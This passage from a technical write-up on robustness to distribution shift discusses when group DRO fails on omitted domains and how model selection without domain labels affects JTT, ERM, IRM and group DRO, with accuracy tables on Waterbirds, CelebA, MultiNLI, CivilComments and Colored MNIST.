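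Without C in the objective, group DRO moves towards B and performs much worse on C than ERM does. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that a similar failure can occur for at least one domain in any division into two or more, unless ERM already solves the group DRO problem over the remaining domains. In that failure, some group DRO solution is worse than ERM on the omitted domain. The result does not mean that every omitted domain suffers.

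In their experiments, group DRO still helped when the domains were defined by only some of the relevant attributes. When they trained it on chest X-rays using only race or only gender, accuracy on the worst combination of the two was about 70%, compared with 41.7% for ERM, although average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 80.9%. On CivilComments, they trained with one identity at a time and tested on all of them. Worst-domain accuracy was between 62.9% and 66.7%, compared with 48.0% for ERM. The CivilComments gain is less certain, because another of their tables lists ERM at 63.2% on this dataset. In these data, the model probably fails on known and omitted groups for similar reasons, so improving accuracy on the known groups also improves it on the omitted ones.

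### Choosing a model without seeing the worst domain

Methods that train without domain labels often still need them during validation to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Gourabathina and colleagues ran JTT and selected models by worst-class accuracy, which requires no domain labels. The table compares the worst-domain accuracy of these models with published results for JTT tuned on worst-domain validation accuracy.

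| Dataset | ERM | JTT, chosen without domain labels | JTT, chosen with domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 71.2 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 48.3 | 81.1 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 65.1 | 72.6 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 51.0 | 69.3 |

Without domain labels for validation, JTT falls below ERM on three of the four datasets. Some of the difference between the last two columns may come from the different implementations, but Idrissi and colleagues also saw large drops when they chose models by average accuracy. Labelling a validation set takes less work than labelling all the training data, but measuring an accuracy of about 80% to within five points still takes roughly 250 examples per domain.

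An unseen domain has no such validation data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing a model. One of them uses data from the test domain, so it is only a reference point. The table shows accuracy on the held-out domain.

| Models chosen on | All datasets: ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Colored MNIST: ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
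| Each training domain, left out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 | 32.2 |
| Data from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 | 61.2 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM beats ERM by 12 points when settings are chosen using the test domain, but the advantage disappears when they are chosen using only the training domains. Models that use colour do well on validation images from the training domains, so choosing by those images favours settings where the penalty has the least effect. To avoid this, Koh and colleagues set aside validation domains that differ from both the training and the test domains, such as photos from a separate set of cameras. This requires enough domains to hold some out, and it helps only if the validation domains differ from the training data in the same way as the domains where people will use the model.
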